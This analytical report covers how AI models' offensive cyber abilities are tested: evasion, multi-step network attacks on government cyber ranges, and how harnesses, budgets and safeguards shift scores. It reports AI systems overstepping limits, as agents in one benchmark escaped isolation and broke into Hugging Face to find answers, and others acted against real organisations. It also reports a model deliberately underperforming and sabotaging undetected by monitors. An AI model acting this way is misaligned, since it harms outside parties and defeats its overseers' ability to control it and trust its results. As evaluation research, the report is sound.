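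The two designs also work best on different models. On Irregular's individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, Sol averaged 85% and Astra 100%, so those tasks can't measure improvement beyond Astra, but FrontierCyber still can. For GLM-5.2, only the smaller tasks showed what the model could do. A government needs the joint test to decide whether a leading model could break into current products unaided, but it will learn more from separate tests about how quickly weaker models are catching up.

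Testers could also take flaws found in one kind of test and use them in the other. Astra exploited several zero-days that Sol never identified. If Irregular described those flaws to Sol and asked only for the exploits, success would show that Sol had mainly lacked the ability to find them, and failure would suggest that it had trouble exploiting them. Neither model could have read about the flaws in training, so the results would avoid the contamination that affects most tests of known flaws. The testers would have to run the test before the details became public, and keep the flaws secret while it ran.

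## Avoiding detection

Even if an exploit works every time, the insurance company's security staff can still notice the break-in and shut it down. There is much less public evidence on whether AI models can avoid detection than on whether they can write the exploit.

### What counts as evasion

Evasion means avoiding notice by a system's defenders, the people or software that must detect an attack before they can respond to it. Defenses such as memory randomization work whether or not anyone is watching, so getting past them is part of exploitation. Mythos Preview's escapes from the V8 sandbox, for example, don't show whether a security team would have noticed the attack.

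Endpoint protection, the security software companies run on each computer, is a borderline case because it can block programs as well as report them. Testers usually count bypassing it as evasion because it acts on what it detects as suspicious.

A model may also hide its behavior from its own developer, which is a different problem. OpenAI runs monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. In tests where OpenAI mostly instructed GPT-6 Astra to get past these monitors, it found that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. An insurance company sees only an intruder's actions on its network, not the reasoning behind them, so a model's success at evading one kind of observer is poor evidence that it can evade the other. The two problems overlap in that a model that deliberately underperformed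 on an evasion test would score below its real ability.

### What a test would have to contain

The test network needs monitoring and everyday staff activity like a real organization's. In an otherwise empty network, everything an intruder does stands out, so detection is too easy.

The test also needs defenders who respond. An alert stops an attack only if someone acts on it, and a team that disconnects a machine within ten minutes gives the agent far less time than one that takes three days. Testers should therefore record how long the defenders took to detect the agent and respond, and compare that with how long the agent needed to reach its goal.

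Counting alerts helps too, but a count of zero can mean either that the agent stayed hidden or that it broke the monitoring, which MITRE now classes as a separate kind of behavior. To tell which happened, testers need a second set of records that the agent can't reach.

Getting caught has to have a consequence for the agent, such as losing network access, and the agent has to be told about it. Otherwise it has no reason to avoid detection. It would also help to run the same tasks with monitoring off, as ExploitGym did with software defenses. An agent that fails only with monitoring on has a problem with evasion. If it also fails with monitoring off, it probably can't do the underlying task.

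Longer attacks are also harder to hide. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of prompting an investigation, independently of the others. The chance of completing *n* actions unnoticed is then 0.99^*n*, which is 90% for 10 actions but only 13% for 200. Real actions aren't independent, but a model could still do well on short evasion tasks and be caught in most long attacks.

### Google DeepMind's complaint in 2025

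In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (March 2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that evaluations focused heavily on exploitation and too little on evasion and persistence, which means keeping access to a system over time. Starting from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, they picked out seven typical kinds of attack and looked for the bottlenecks in each, meaning the stages that require the most time, money or skill. They reasoned that AI is most dangerous where it greatly reduces those requirements, and that tests limited to exploitation would miss such reductions at other stages.

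In one evaluation, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 private tasks, with 30 commands allowed for each. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, the evaluation's term for avoiding detection and attribution, but only 6.25% on exploitation.

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better on operational security because those tasks depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, the 40% success rate partly reflects the format of the tasks. There may also have been very few tasks, since two successes in five would give 40%. The paper's conclusion that the model could be moderately effective at helping attackers stay undetected is therefore weakly supported, but the paper was right that this area had been neglected.

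### What has changed since

Testers now often treat evasion as an ability in its own right. Irregular's SOLVE+, a system for rating how difficult an attack scenario would be for a person, scores operational security separately from exploit development. If a step requires two skills with difficulty scores *a* and *b*, the score for the step is

ln(e^*a* + e^*b* − 1)

In Irregular's scoring system, a step rated 3.0 for exploitation and 1.9 for operational security gets a total of 3.2, so the need to stay hidden barely raises the score. This may be reasonable for a human expert whose skills are fairly even. But a model that is excellent at exploitation and mediocre at evasion could fail mainly because of evasion, even though that part has the lower rating. Irregular also publishes the separate ratings, which helps, and describes the system as an early version open for comment.

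Two public benchmarks followed in 2026. *BypassGym* (2026) tests agents against six endpoint-protection products that organizations use. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) ran eight models five times each on 14 tasks based on mistakes that AI agents had made in real security testing. No model scored above 54% on its main measure, the share of runs in which the agent both completes the task and stays stealthy.

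That 54% is weak evidence about what the models could do if they tried to hide. Dawson and Wood deliberately gave no instructions for or against stealth, so the result reflects the models' habits more than their abilities. Three AI judges scored each run by reading its record and voting, with no defenders or alerts involved. The researchers haven't yet compared these verdicts with those of human experts. The judges also penalized some behavior, such as damaging the target's data, that a professional tester should avoid even if nobody would notice.

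The consulting firm Booz Allen used better evidence. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, it tracked models' progress through a defended network using traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, and ignored the models' own claims. This makes it harder for a model to get credit for something it didn't do. But measuring how far a model got doesn't establish whether defenders would have caught it on the way.

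Government tests have changed more slowly. In February 2025, Ghanem described AISI ranges with defensive tools, but the ranges used to test Mythos Preview in April 2026 had none. This is one reason AISI couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has automated endpoint protection but no security team and no human or AI response (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

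OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a similar gap. Its only separate score for evasion comes from Irregular, even though OpenAI writes that it considers whether Astra makes it easier to sustain an intrusion, which depends partly on not being caught.

Few tests yet include defenders who fight back. In one set of 20 experiments with AI defenders, attacking agents broke into a simulated company network all ten times, but on a simulated military network the defenders won or forced a stalemate all ten times. Changing the defending model did not alter this pattern. A single evasion score would have been badly misleading for at least one network.

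*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, argues that testers need active defenders now that models can solve so many tasks without them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every puzzle from RAND's earlier study of human participants in under an hour each. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with active defenders cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders are also getting help from AI, so the same model could score lower next year because its opponents had improved.

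### Irregular's 52%

The main public figures on evasion come from Irregular's set of 22 short tasks. Irregular reported these average success rates in September 2026:

| Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Exploitation and evasion may be separate abilities, and OpenAI may have improved one without improving the other. This is the obvious interpretation, but the test is too small and coarse to establish it.

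Irregular doesn't say how many of the 22 tasks involve evasion, but its other figures narrow this down. Astra solved 20 tasks at least once. Since it averaged 100% in the other two categories, both of the tasks it never solved must be evasion tasks. If every task counts equally, an average of 52% with two zeros requires at least five evasion tasks. With *n* evasion tasks, Astra's average on those it did solve would be

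0.52*n* / (*n* − 2)

Excluding the two tasks it always failed, Astra's average success rate is 87% if there were five tasks in total, 73% if there were seven and 65% if there were ten. Its overall rate of about half therefore combines complete failure on two tasks with usual success on the others, at least if there were no more than about ten in total. The two failures might reflect a limit on its ability to evade defenders, or those tasks might be unusually hard or even impossible. Without them, its evasion score would be much closer to its exploitation score.

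The lack of improvement over Sol is harder to dismiss, because Astra had room to improve even on the tasks it sometimes solved. But if each model attempted each of the seven evasion tasks five times, luck alone could shift the difference between them by 15 to 20 points, which could hide an improvement as large as the 15-point gain in exploitation. Irregular doesn't report the number of runs, so outsiders can't calculate the actual margin of error.

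Comparing these figures with DeepMind's doesn't settle the question either, though both sets of tasks came from the same company (Irregular was called Pattern Labs in early 2025). Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better at evasion than at exploitation, while Astra did much better at exploitation. Two separate abilities could explain this, but so could a single general ability if the evasion tasks were easier than the exploitation tasks in 2025 and harder in 2026. A better test would give a dozen models several dozen tasks of each kind. Substantially different model rankings on the two kinds would be good evidence of separate abilities.

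The 52% doesn't mean that defenders would catch an attacker using Astra about half the time. The tasks are short, so the risk of being caught in a long attack could be much higher. But many small organizations have nobody watching their networks, and an attacker who chooses one of them may hardly need to hide.

### Testing evasion without teaching it

A detailed public test of evasion could help attackers avoid detection. The tasks and successful runs would show what works, and someone could use an automatic score for not being caught to train a model. The danger may also last longer than with exploits, because a patch stops an exploit on every machine that installs it, while a way of avoiding notice may work in many networks until defenders learn to recognize it.

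Dawson and Wood nevertheless released all of StealthBench, including its tasks and the records of the agents' runs. They argue that an agent's mistakes are the signals defenders should look for. This is a decent argument for publishing the failures, but a much weaker one for publishing the successes, which defenders could study privately.

The usual alternative is to restrict access to the test. Rodriguez and colleagues used private tasks, which also made it unlikely that Gemini had seen the answers in training. But outsiders then have to trust the tester. Restricted tests would be more credible if a government institute or a second company could inspect the tasks and repeat some of the runs.

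Testers can also publish scores without the methods behind them. Attackers could use a table showing which security product missed the most intrusions to choose which companies to target, but publishing averages across products would avoid most of that risk. Irregular could publish the number of evasion tasks and runs, the share of failures that involved detection, and how long detection took. These figures would make the 52% much easier to interpret without revealing how to evade detection.

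## Carrying an attack through a whole network

Campaign execution is the ability to carry a whole attack through to a high-level goal, such as getting from one clerk's compromised computer to an insurance company's customer database. It involves planning a route, chaining steps so that each uses what the earlier ones produced, and finding another way when a step fails.

### How a campaign differs from an exploit

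Many campaigns need no new exploit. If a manager at the insurer reuses a password that leaked from another website, an intruder may be able to log in with it, and careless settings or unpatched N-days may be enough for the rest of the attack. A model might therefore steal the database without being able to exploit V8, and a perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't mean it could find the database.

Being good at each step isn't enough either, because small failure rates compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. The agent then finishes the attack about 3% of the time (0.9^32). If it can notice each failure and retry the step once, it completes each step 99% of the time and the whole attack about 72% of the time (0.99^32). The improvement comes entirely from recovering from failures, since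 each try still has a 90% chance of success.

Real failures aren't independent, because an agent that has misunderstood the network may fail the second time for the same reason as the first.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that tests of isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real campaign and how its steps depend on each other. AISI uses narrow tasks to test particular skills and cyber ranges to test sustained planning and execution.

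### The Last Ones

The older of AISI's main ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The agent can reach the network at the start but has no passwords. A planted 32-step route leads from exploring the network to taking it over completely.

AISI's estimate that a human would need 20 hours to complete the range is rough, since the abstract of its research paper gives 14 hours for an expert.

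The paper covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which completed the whole attack. On a fixed budget of text, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. With ten times the budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI reported in April that it had done so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

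The change from three to six completions in ten attempts is weak evidence that the later version was better. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, the later one would finish at least three more times than the earlier one about one time in eight. The difference between finishing sometimes and never finishing is more informative, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also had ten attempts each and neither finished.

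Scores on isolated tasks only partly predicted this difference. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on AISI's harder narrow tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. Someone who saw only those scores would have expected Mythos Preview to do better on the range, but might not have guessed that it would be the only one of the two to take over the network.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery in factories and power stations. The most recent models in AISI's paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

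Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower in April either. But AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the part of the range with ordinary office technology and had little chance to attack the machinery.

The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported in May. No model had finished that range before, so this is better evidence of improvement than the version's result on The Last Ones. AISI pointed out that a later version of an existing model can be noticeably stronger than the earlier one. A government that tests each model only once, at launch, could miss a change like this.

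Both ranges are small, have no defenders, and start after the attacker has gained access to the network. Finishing them shows that a model can take over a poorly protected network from the inside.

### Counting steps or counting completed goals

Testers can score an agent on a range by how many steps it completed or by whether it reached the goal. The choice can change how models rank and how early anyone notices progress.

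Counting the steps a model completes shows progress sooner than counting completed attacks. The average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose almost sixfold between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, but none of the seven models completed the whole attack. Anyone counting only completed attacks would have had no warning before Mythos Preview finished the range in April.

The steps aren't equally hard. The best run in AISI's paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the other ten, so five extra steps near the end of this range represent much more progress than five near the beginning.

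An average also hides how the runs differed. Much of the gap between the averages for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 came from the few runs that Mythos Preview completed. Its three complete runs in April account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which never finished. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos Preview, because it leaves out that model's three best runs and none of Opus 4.6's.

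Step counts can also understate a model's ability when an early obstacle blocks everything after it, as happened in Cooling Tower. A model that could do all seven steps except the second would still score one. Testers could check for this by starting some runs past the obstacle.

Counting completed goals avoids most of these difficulties, because the result doesn't depend on how the designers divided up the route or which route the agent took. It is also closer to what the attacker wants, since an intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps may leave without the database.

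But an unfinished attack can still do serious harm. An intruder might read thousands of medical claims without ever taking over the insurer's whole network. Milestones that correspond to real damage, such as reading private files or gaining an administrator's powers, would measure this harm better than a step count or a single pass mark. AISI already groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones, shown on the chart that The Decoder reproduced.

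For models that never finish an attack, the number of steps or milestones completed is the only useful score. Once models finish regularly, the completion rate matters more. It makes sense to publish both, along with the result of each run, so that readers can tell an agent that always stops halfway from one that finishes half the time and otherwise gets nowhere.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI said that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on December 1, 2026.

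AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) aims to test whether a model can discover and exploit a way through a company network where nobody deliberately left one. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

Zorz reports that the network has separate corporate, management and research divisions. Its defenses include a dedicated computer for administrators' work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection. AISI told the agents to gain administrator control over the Windows computers in the research division, but gave them no guidance on how to do it.

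AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that reached the goal | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would still leave the model's success rate at 92%.

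These results are strong evidence that both Astra models are reliable on this network. With 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78%, and 11 in 11 imply at least 76%. But all the runs were against one network, so they don't show that either model would succeed against most networks with similar protections.

News coverage focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Even so, the medians show a large improvement between the two Astra models, with cost falling by 61% and time by 64%. A cost of $168 per success would deter very few criminals.

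Some reports compare the five hours with the five months that AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building one. The five months are not an estimate of how long a human attacker would need.

### Why Zero Energy tests more than chaining

An agent on The Last Ones has to find and follow an existing route, while the agents on Zero Energy had to do their own research. They formed hypotheses about the network's protected services, ran experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges, and Zorz reports that AISI considers it a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

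That makes the two Astra models' success more impressive, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure harder to interpret. Sol may have failed to find usable weaknesses, or it may have found some but failed to combine them into an attack. AISI says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger text budget or different instructions.

Testers can't count steps here as they can on The Last Ones, because the designers didn't set a route to divide into steps. They could still record which of the network's three divisions an agent took control of, and how long each one took. This would help distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress, even if the two took different routes.

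Zero Energy is already too easy in one sense, since the two Astra models now differ on it only in cost and time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the test to last a lot longer.

The results are also hard to turn into a rate of progress. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference. It has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, though it plans to test other developers' models. Testing Mythos Preview would be especially helpful because it would show how a model that sometimes finishes The Last Ones does on the harder range.

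### How far the result applies to real networks

Several of the test's conditions favored the models, the most important being that Zero Energy had no defenders to respond to an intrusion. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted nearly two days. On a well-monitored network, defenders would have had that long to notice it and disconnect the machines it was using. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have kept their access long enough to reach the goal.

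The network also lacked some protections that a careful company might have. Zorz reports that AISI turned off a group of Windows security features because they didn't work well with the software that simulated the machines. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 onward, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Either condition could have made the task easier. Rerunning the test with both corrected would show how much they mattered.

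AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which affects who could repeat the attack but not how hard the network was to break into. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the model can do but reveals very little about how well those safeguards work.

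The network's size and design could have made the attack easier or harder. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual today because most organizations rely on cloud services. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a real company. A larger network gives an attacker more to search through but also more mistakes to find, so it isn't always safer.

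The models also had no internet access and no human to suggest ideas when they got stuck, which held them back. AISI says that better harnesses, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though human attackers working with models may be the more immediate danger.

AISI therefore describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' abilities, since they can do at least what they did in the test and probably more. But a competent security team at a real company could make the success rate much lower than 100%, so the result isn't a minimum success rate for real attacks. AISI also considers the result to support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models at the top level of its safety framework, though that decision depends on what the level requires.

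### Starting outside and starting inside

AISI meant the agents to start outside the company's protected network and break in, but a configuration mistake gave them a direct connection to internal systems that they should have had to reach through other machines. Although the agents still had no passwords, AISI treats them as having started with a foothold, meaning some access to the inside of the network.

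The mistake makes Zero Energy more like The Last Ones, which was designed to start after the attacker had gained access. This may make the comparison between the two ranges slightly cleaner. But the Zero Energy results can't show that the Astra models could have got in from outside.

The chance that an outside attacker reaches the goal is

chance of getting in × chance of reaching the goal once inside

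Zero Energy provides evidence only about the second part. If GPT-6.2 Astra could get into such a network 20% of the time and then had at least the 78% chance calculated above, its overall chance would be at least about 16%. If it could always get in, its overall chance would be at least 78%. The formula also assumes that a foothold the agent gains itself is as useful as the one AISI accidentally supplied. The agent's own foothold might be less useful, because a single clerk's computer may reach far fewer internal systems.

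In the next version of the range, AISI plans to start some agents outside the network and others with an existing foothold. This should be much more informative than correcting the mistake and running only the original test, because if an agent failed to get in, that test wouldn't show whether it could have done anything once inside.

There is some reason to expect different results when a model starts outside the network than when it starts inside. On one open collection of simulated networks, GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of tasks that involved breaking in through web applications and 31.7% of tasks that began with a foothold and involved spreading further. With more specific hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%, respectively. These were different tasks, so the second kind may have been easier, and GPT-5.5 is much weaker than either Astra model. Still, the results suggest that a score from inside the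 network could considerably overstate what the model can do from outside.

The inside score still matters to companies with strong outer defenses, because an attacker can get a foothold by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password, then use a model for the rest of the attack. The accidental starting position in Zero Energy may be fairly realistic for that attacker.

### CyScenarioBench

A range tests one network thoroughly, while CyScenarioBench spreads its runs over ten scenarios in which the agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Irregular designed the benchmark partly out of concern that models could let people with little skill carry out complex attacks.

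In September 2026, Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in 27% of runs on average and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, but it failed every run of one of the ten scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, its average on the other nine was about 66%, so it failed about a third of the time even on scenarios it could complete.

These scores differ a lot from those on Irregular's short network-attack tasks, where Sol averaged 94% and Astra 100%. For Sol, small failures adding up over many steps could explain the whole gap. An agent that completes each step 94% of the time, with no chance to recover, would finish a 21-step attack about 27% of the time.

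That explanation doesn't work for Astra, which averaged 100% on the short tasks but failed 41% of its scenario runs. Either the scenarios contain steps harder than the short tasks, or Astra sometimes plans badly or loses track of what it has learned. Irregular could find out which by giving Astra each unfinished step from the failed runs as a separate task. If Astra could complete them all, the problem would be in planning or recovery, and a better harness might fix much of it.

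The 59% is also compatible with GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy, because it is an average over ten networks and success rates can vary widely between them. A model that succeeded every time on six networks and never on the other four would average 60%, but a test on any single network would give either 100% or zero. Astra's actual results were more mixed, since it solved nine scenarios at least once. The two tests may also differ in difficulty and in how long the agent can work.

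The average over ten scenarios is probably the better starting point for a company that wants to estimate how Astra would do against a network it hasn't been tested on. But ten is a small sample of the networks companies run, and the average would depend heavily on which ten Irregular chose.

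## Conditions that change a result

GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym roughly doubled between May and June 2026, although the model was nominally the same. Every score is for a model in a particular harness, on a particular budget, with its safeguards on or off and with or without internet access. Readers who don't know these conditions can mistake a change in them for a change in the model.

### The harness

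Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench in three settings to find out how much the harness matters. In the main setting, every model used the same simple harness. In the second, the harness also sent the model short reminders during the run. In the third, they ran only GPT-5.5, using Codex, the harness OpenAI supplies to its customers.

The table shows how many of the 41 flaws some of the models took to each stage, in the main setting and with coaching.

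| Model | Triggered | Control inside sandbox | Control beyond sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

At the middle tier, control inside the sandbox, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 without coaching but far behind with it. The ranking of the two models at that tier therefore depends on whether testers provide coaching.

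GPT-5.5's improvement is probably real, since it also reached the middle tier on 20 flaws in Codex. Codex also cost less, at about $10 per run compared with $51 in the main setting. The harness made a large difference to GPT-5.5's results in the middle of the scale, but neither change of harness helped it much with the sandbox, at the top of the scale.

Technical trouble, rather than Gemini's response to coaching, may explain much of its drop from 16 to 8. Lee and Brumley report that about three times as many of its coached runs ended early because the connection to the model failed, and such runs don't measure ability. With coaching, the number of flaws for which Gemini reached the faulty code also fell from 40 to 29, although the patch makes that step easy.

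Mythos Preview produced full exploits for 18 flaws in the main setting and 16 with coaching, a difference small enough to be chance. It exploited 21 different flaws across the two settings, so it must have exploited 13 in both, five only in the main setting and three only with coaching.

Lee and Brumley use the uncoached results as their headline because coached results partly measure how well a model follows instructions. That makes sense for comparing models, but an attacker will use whichever harness works best. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues instead ran most models in the model developers' own harnesses, which is closer to how people use them. One exception was GLM-5.1, a Chinese model they ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Its low score could partly reflect a harness designed for another company's models.

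### Booz Allen's ranking

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks nine American and nine Chinese models that worked with almost no harness. Each model controlled an attacking computer and issued commands one at a time. A model's score, the Cyber Weapon Index, is the average of its score for finding flaws in compiled programs and its score for how far it got through a defended company network. Claude Mythos came first with 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13.

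The firm then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and found that the model "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web said that a cheap piece of software had erased the ranking. If so, a model's low position in the index is little reassurance, because a harness is much easier to build than a model.

The evidence for this is thin. Booz Allen's findings include no score for Sonnet 5 with the harness, so readers can't tell how close it came. The claim probably covers only the network attack, since Sonnet scored zero for finding flaws and the firm describes the harness as helping models that had stalled just short of taking over the network. Mythos also had little room to improve on the easier version of that attack, in which the model starts with a stolen password. It took full control in every attempt, so a much less capable model could tie with it.

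The index has other problems. Reports that only Mythos completed the attack are true of the harder version, where the model starts without a password, but the firm's table lists four models as reaching the final goal. The report also says that models of every kind scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but eight of the 18 scored zero for vulnerability research, which is supposed to include that flaw.

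Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and announced the index in the same press release as a new product for defending against AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in the idea that even low-ranked models are dangerous. But it is not the only source for the general point about harnesses. Anthropic, which studies how attackers misuse its models, expects the software around a model to become what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers.

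### The budget

The kind of limit testers put on a run favors some models over others. A limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, penalizes models that reason at length.

Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time or spending because they considered a turn the same unit of effort for every model. They report that the number of turns models took to reach the same tier differed by at most about a factor of two, while the time varied more than tenfold. The figure for turns is roughly right at the middle tier but not at the lowest one. Among the runs that reached the faulty code, Claude Haiku 4.5 took an average of 32 turns to get there and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 144, or 4.5 times as many.

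The difference in time was still far larger. Haiku averaged about three minutes and Gemini almost four hours, though a few extremely slow runs probably account for much of Gemini's average. A two-hour limit would have ended some of those runs before the model had reached the flaw. Limiting turns is therefore fairer than limiting hours, but it still favors models that do more in each turn, and the amount of text a model writes per turn varies about threefold.

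The size of the budget can matter as much as the unit. On AISI's range The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, and success was still rising at the larger budget. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have missed more than a third of the steps the model completed with 100 million.

If every tenfold increase in budget kept adding six steps, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times the larger budget to average all 32. The later steps take human experts longer, so the model could need an even bigger budget, or might never average all 32 steps at any budget.

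Budgets also affect comparisons between models. If only the stronger of two models keeps making progress, as Mythos Preview did in ExploitGym's longer runs, a short limit makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. AISI found that raising the limit changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

AISI warned in July 2026 that developers and governments could underestimate models if they rely on cheap tests, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI acknowledged that the most informative tests may be expensive. Testers can save money by repeating only the tasks whose results are still uncertain, and AISI has released a free tool for this.

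The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. A government worried about well-funded attackers needs to know what a model can do with a very large budget, while a small company may care more about what a criminal could do for $50. Testers can serve both by publishing success rates at several budgets. This takes little extra work, because they can read the results for smaller budgets from the records of the runs with the largest budget, provided the agent didn't plan its work around the larger limit.

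### Safeguards on and off

A test with safeguards off measures ability, meaning what the model can do. A test with safeguards on measures exposure, meaning what an ordinary user can get it to do. If safeguards block a fraction *b* of attempts and the model succeeds in a fraction *s* of the rest, then

exposure = (1 − *b*) × *s*

A model that solves 40% of tasks with safeguards off would solve 2% with safeguards that block 95% of attempts. This assumes that safeguards block easy and hard tasks equally often, which may not be true. Users would also succeed on more than 2% of tasks if they can keep trying, and on fewer if the developer notices the attempts and closes their accounts.

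To measure ability, Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym experiments on models without safeguards, which they accessed through programs for trusted researchers. Their results therefore don't show what a member of the public could have done with the same models.

Ability and exposure both need to be measured, because neither can stand in for the other. Developers need to measure ability because safeguards can fail, and because they need to know what those safeguards are holding back. They also need to measure exposure, since two equally able models can pose very different immediate risks. For an open-weight model, the two measures are nearly the same, because users run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them or refuse access.

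Test results are hard to interpret when they mix what a model can do with what it is allowed to do. Booz Allen reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model refused one of its attack tasks, while a version for cybersecurity work accepted the same task. Counting the refusal as a failure would make the two versions appear to differ in skill, when they may differ mainly in their permissions.

The problem had grown by October 28, when Booz Allen (2026) updated its index. The index then covered 30 models and ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because the firm lacked special authorization from their developers. Models that refuse attacks can still help find flaws, so averaging the two parts of the index for such a model could mix a measure of exposure with a measure of ability. Grok-4.5 had come second in September, so someone who overlooked the refusals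 might think that xAI's newer model, Grok 4.7, was worse at hacking.

Booz Allen marks these models with an asterisk, which is better than reporting a low score without explanation. Leaving the attack score blank and publishing the refusal rate separately would be better still. Refusal rates also need a description of the test setup, because the firm found that the same model could refuse a task in one setup and perform it in another.

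### Tests that reached real systems

Some tests give agents internet access because real attackers have it and agents may need to download ordinary tools. Other tests try to keep agents offline, but their success depends on how well the barriers around the agents work. In the summer of 2026, agents in several evaluations acted against real people or organizations outside the test.

OpenAI disclosed the best-known case in July. Its agents were working on the ExploitGym benchmark in an isolated research environment, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, according to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026). The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They gained access to the internet, identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a likely source of information about the benchmark,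 and broke into its systems.

Those runs can't be used to measure performance on ExploitGym's tasks, because the agents looked for the answers instead of doing the assigned work. The runs are still evidence of ability, and in one respect they are more convincing than an ExploitGym score, because the agents broke into a real company that nobody had prepared as a target. But one break-in doesn't show how often the models could do it again.

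AISI's agents, by contrast, didn't have to escape to reach the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), the institute had deliberately given them open internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It ran a challenge on two cyber ranges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations.

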